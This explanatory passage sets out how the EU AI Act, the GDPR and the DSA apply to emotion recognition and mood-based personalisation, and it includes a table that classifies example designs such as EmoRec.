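The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. A system that infers emotions only from other data therefore falls outside the definition, however accurate it is. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission treated how someone types as biometric, but not what they write.

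A design outside that definition can still count as profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), where profiling includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's preferences or behaviour.

| Design | Emotion recognition under the AI Act | Profiling under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A camera reads a viewer's face to choose the next video | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant picks music from the sound of a person's voice | Yes | Yes |
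| An app infers stress from typing rhythm | Yes, in the Commission's view | Yes |
| EmoRec scores the tone of articles a person has opened | Probably not | Yes |
| A news site asks readers their mood and matches it | No | Probably |
| A service scores films' emotions from reviews | No | Not by itself |

The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Entertainment apps may still infer emotions from faces, but since 2 August 2026 they have had to tell the people concerned. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, with further duties that now start in December 2027. Its definition of emotion recognition may not cover a feed that infers sadness from how long someone lingers on sad videos, because although lingering is behaviour, a viewing log is very different from a facial scan.

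For text-based systems like EmoRec, the data protection rules matter more. A very large platform could not use an emotional profile in the non-profiled feed it offers under Article 38. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that a platform should present the profiled and non-profiled feeds equally, should not nudge people towards the profiled one, and should stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled one is on. The non-profiled feed could still use emotion diversification if the diversification drew on popular films and not on predictions about the viewer.

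The GDPR's list of specially protected data includes health but not feelings. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection extends to sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. A profile showing that someone likes sad songs is probably ordinary personal data, but if a service concludes from a profile that the person is depressed, that is probably health data, which the service would normally need explicit consent to use. The EDPB also does not rule out that showing someone particular content could count as an automated "decision", which the GDPR limits more strictly, if the consequences for that person are serious.

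The AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Using AI to make a climate column more hopeful to suit a reader's mood probably would not meet that test. Since August 2026, the Act has separately required publishers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If an editor approved hopeful, fearful and angry versions of a column, this rule would not require the newspaper to tell readers that the other versions existed.
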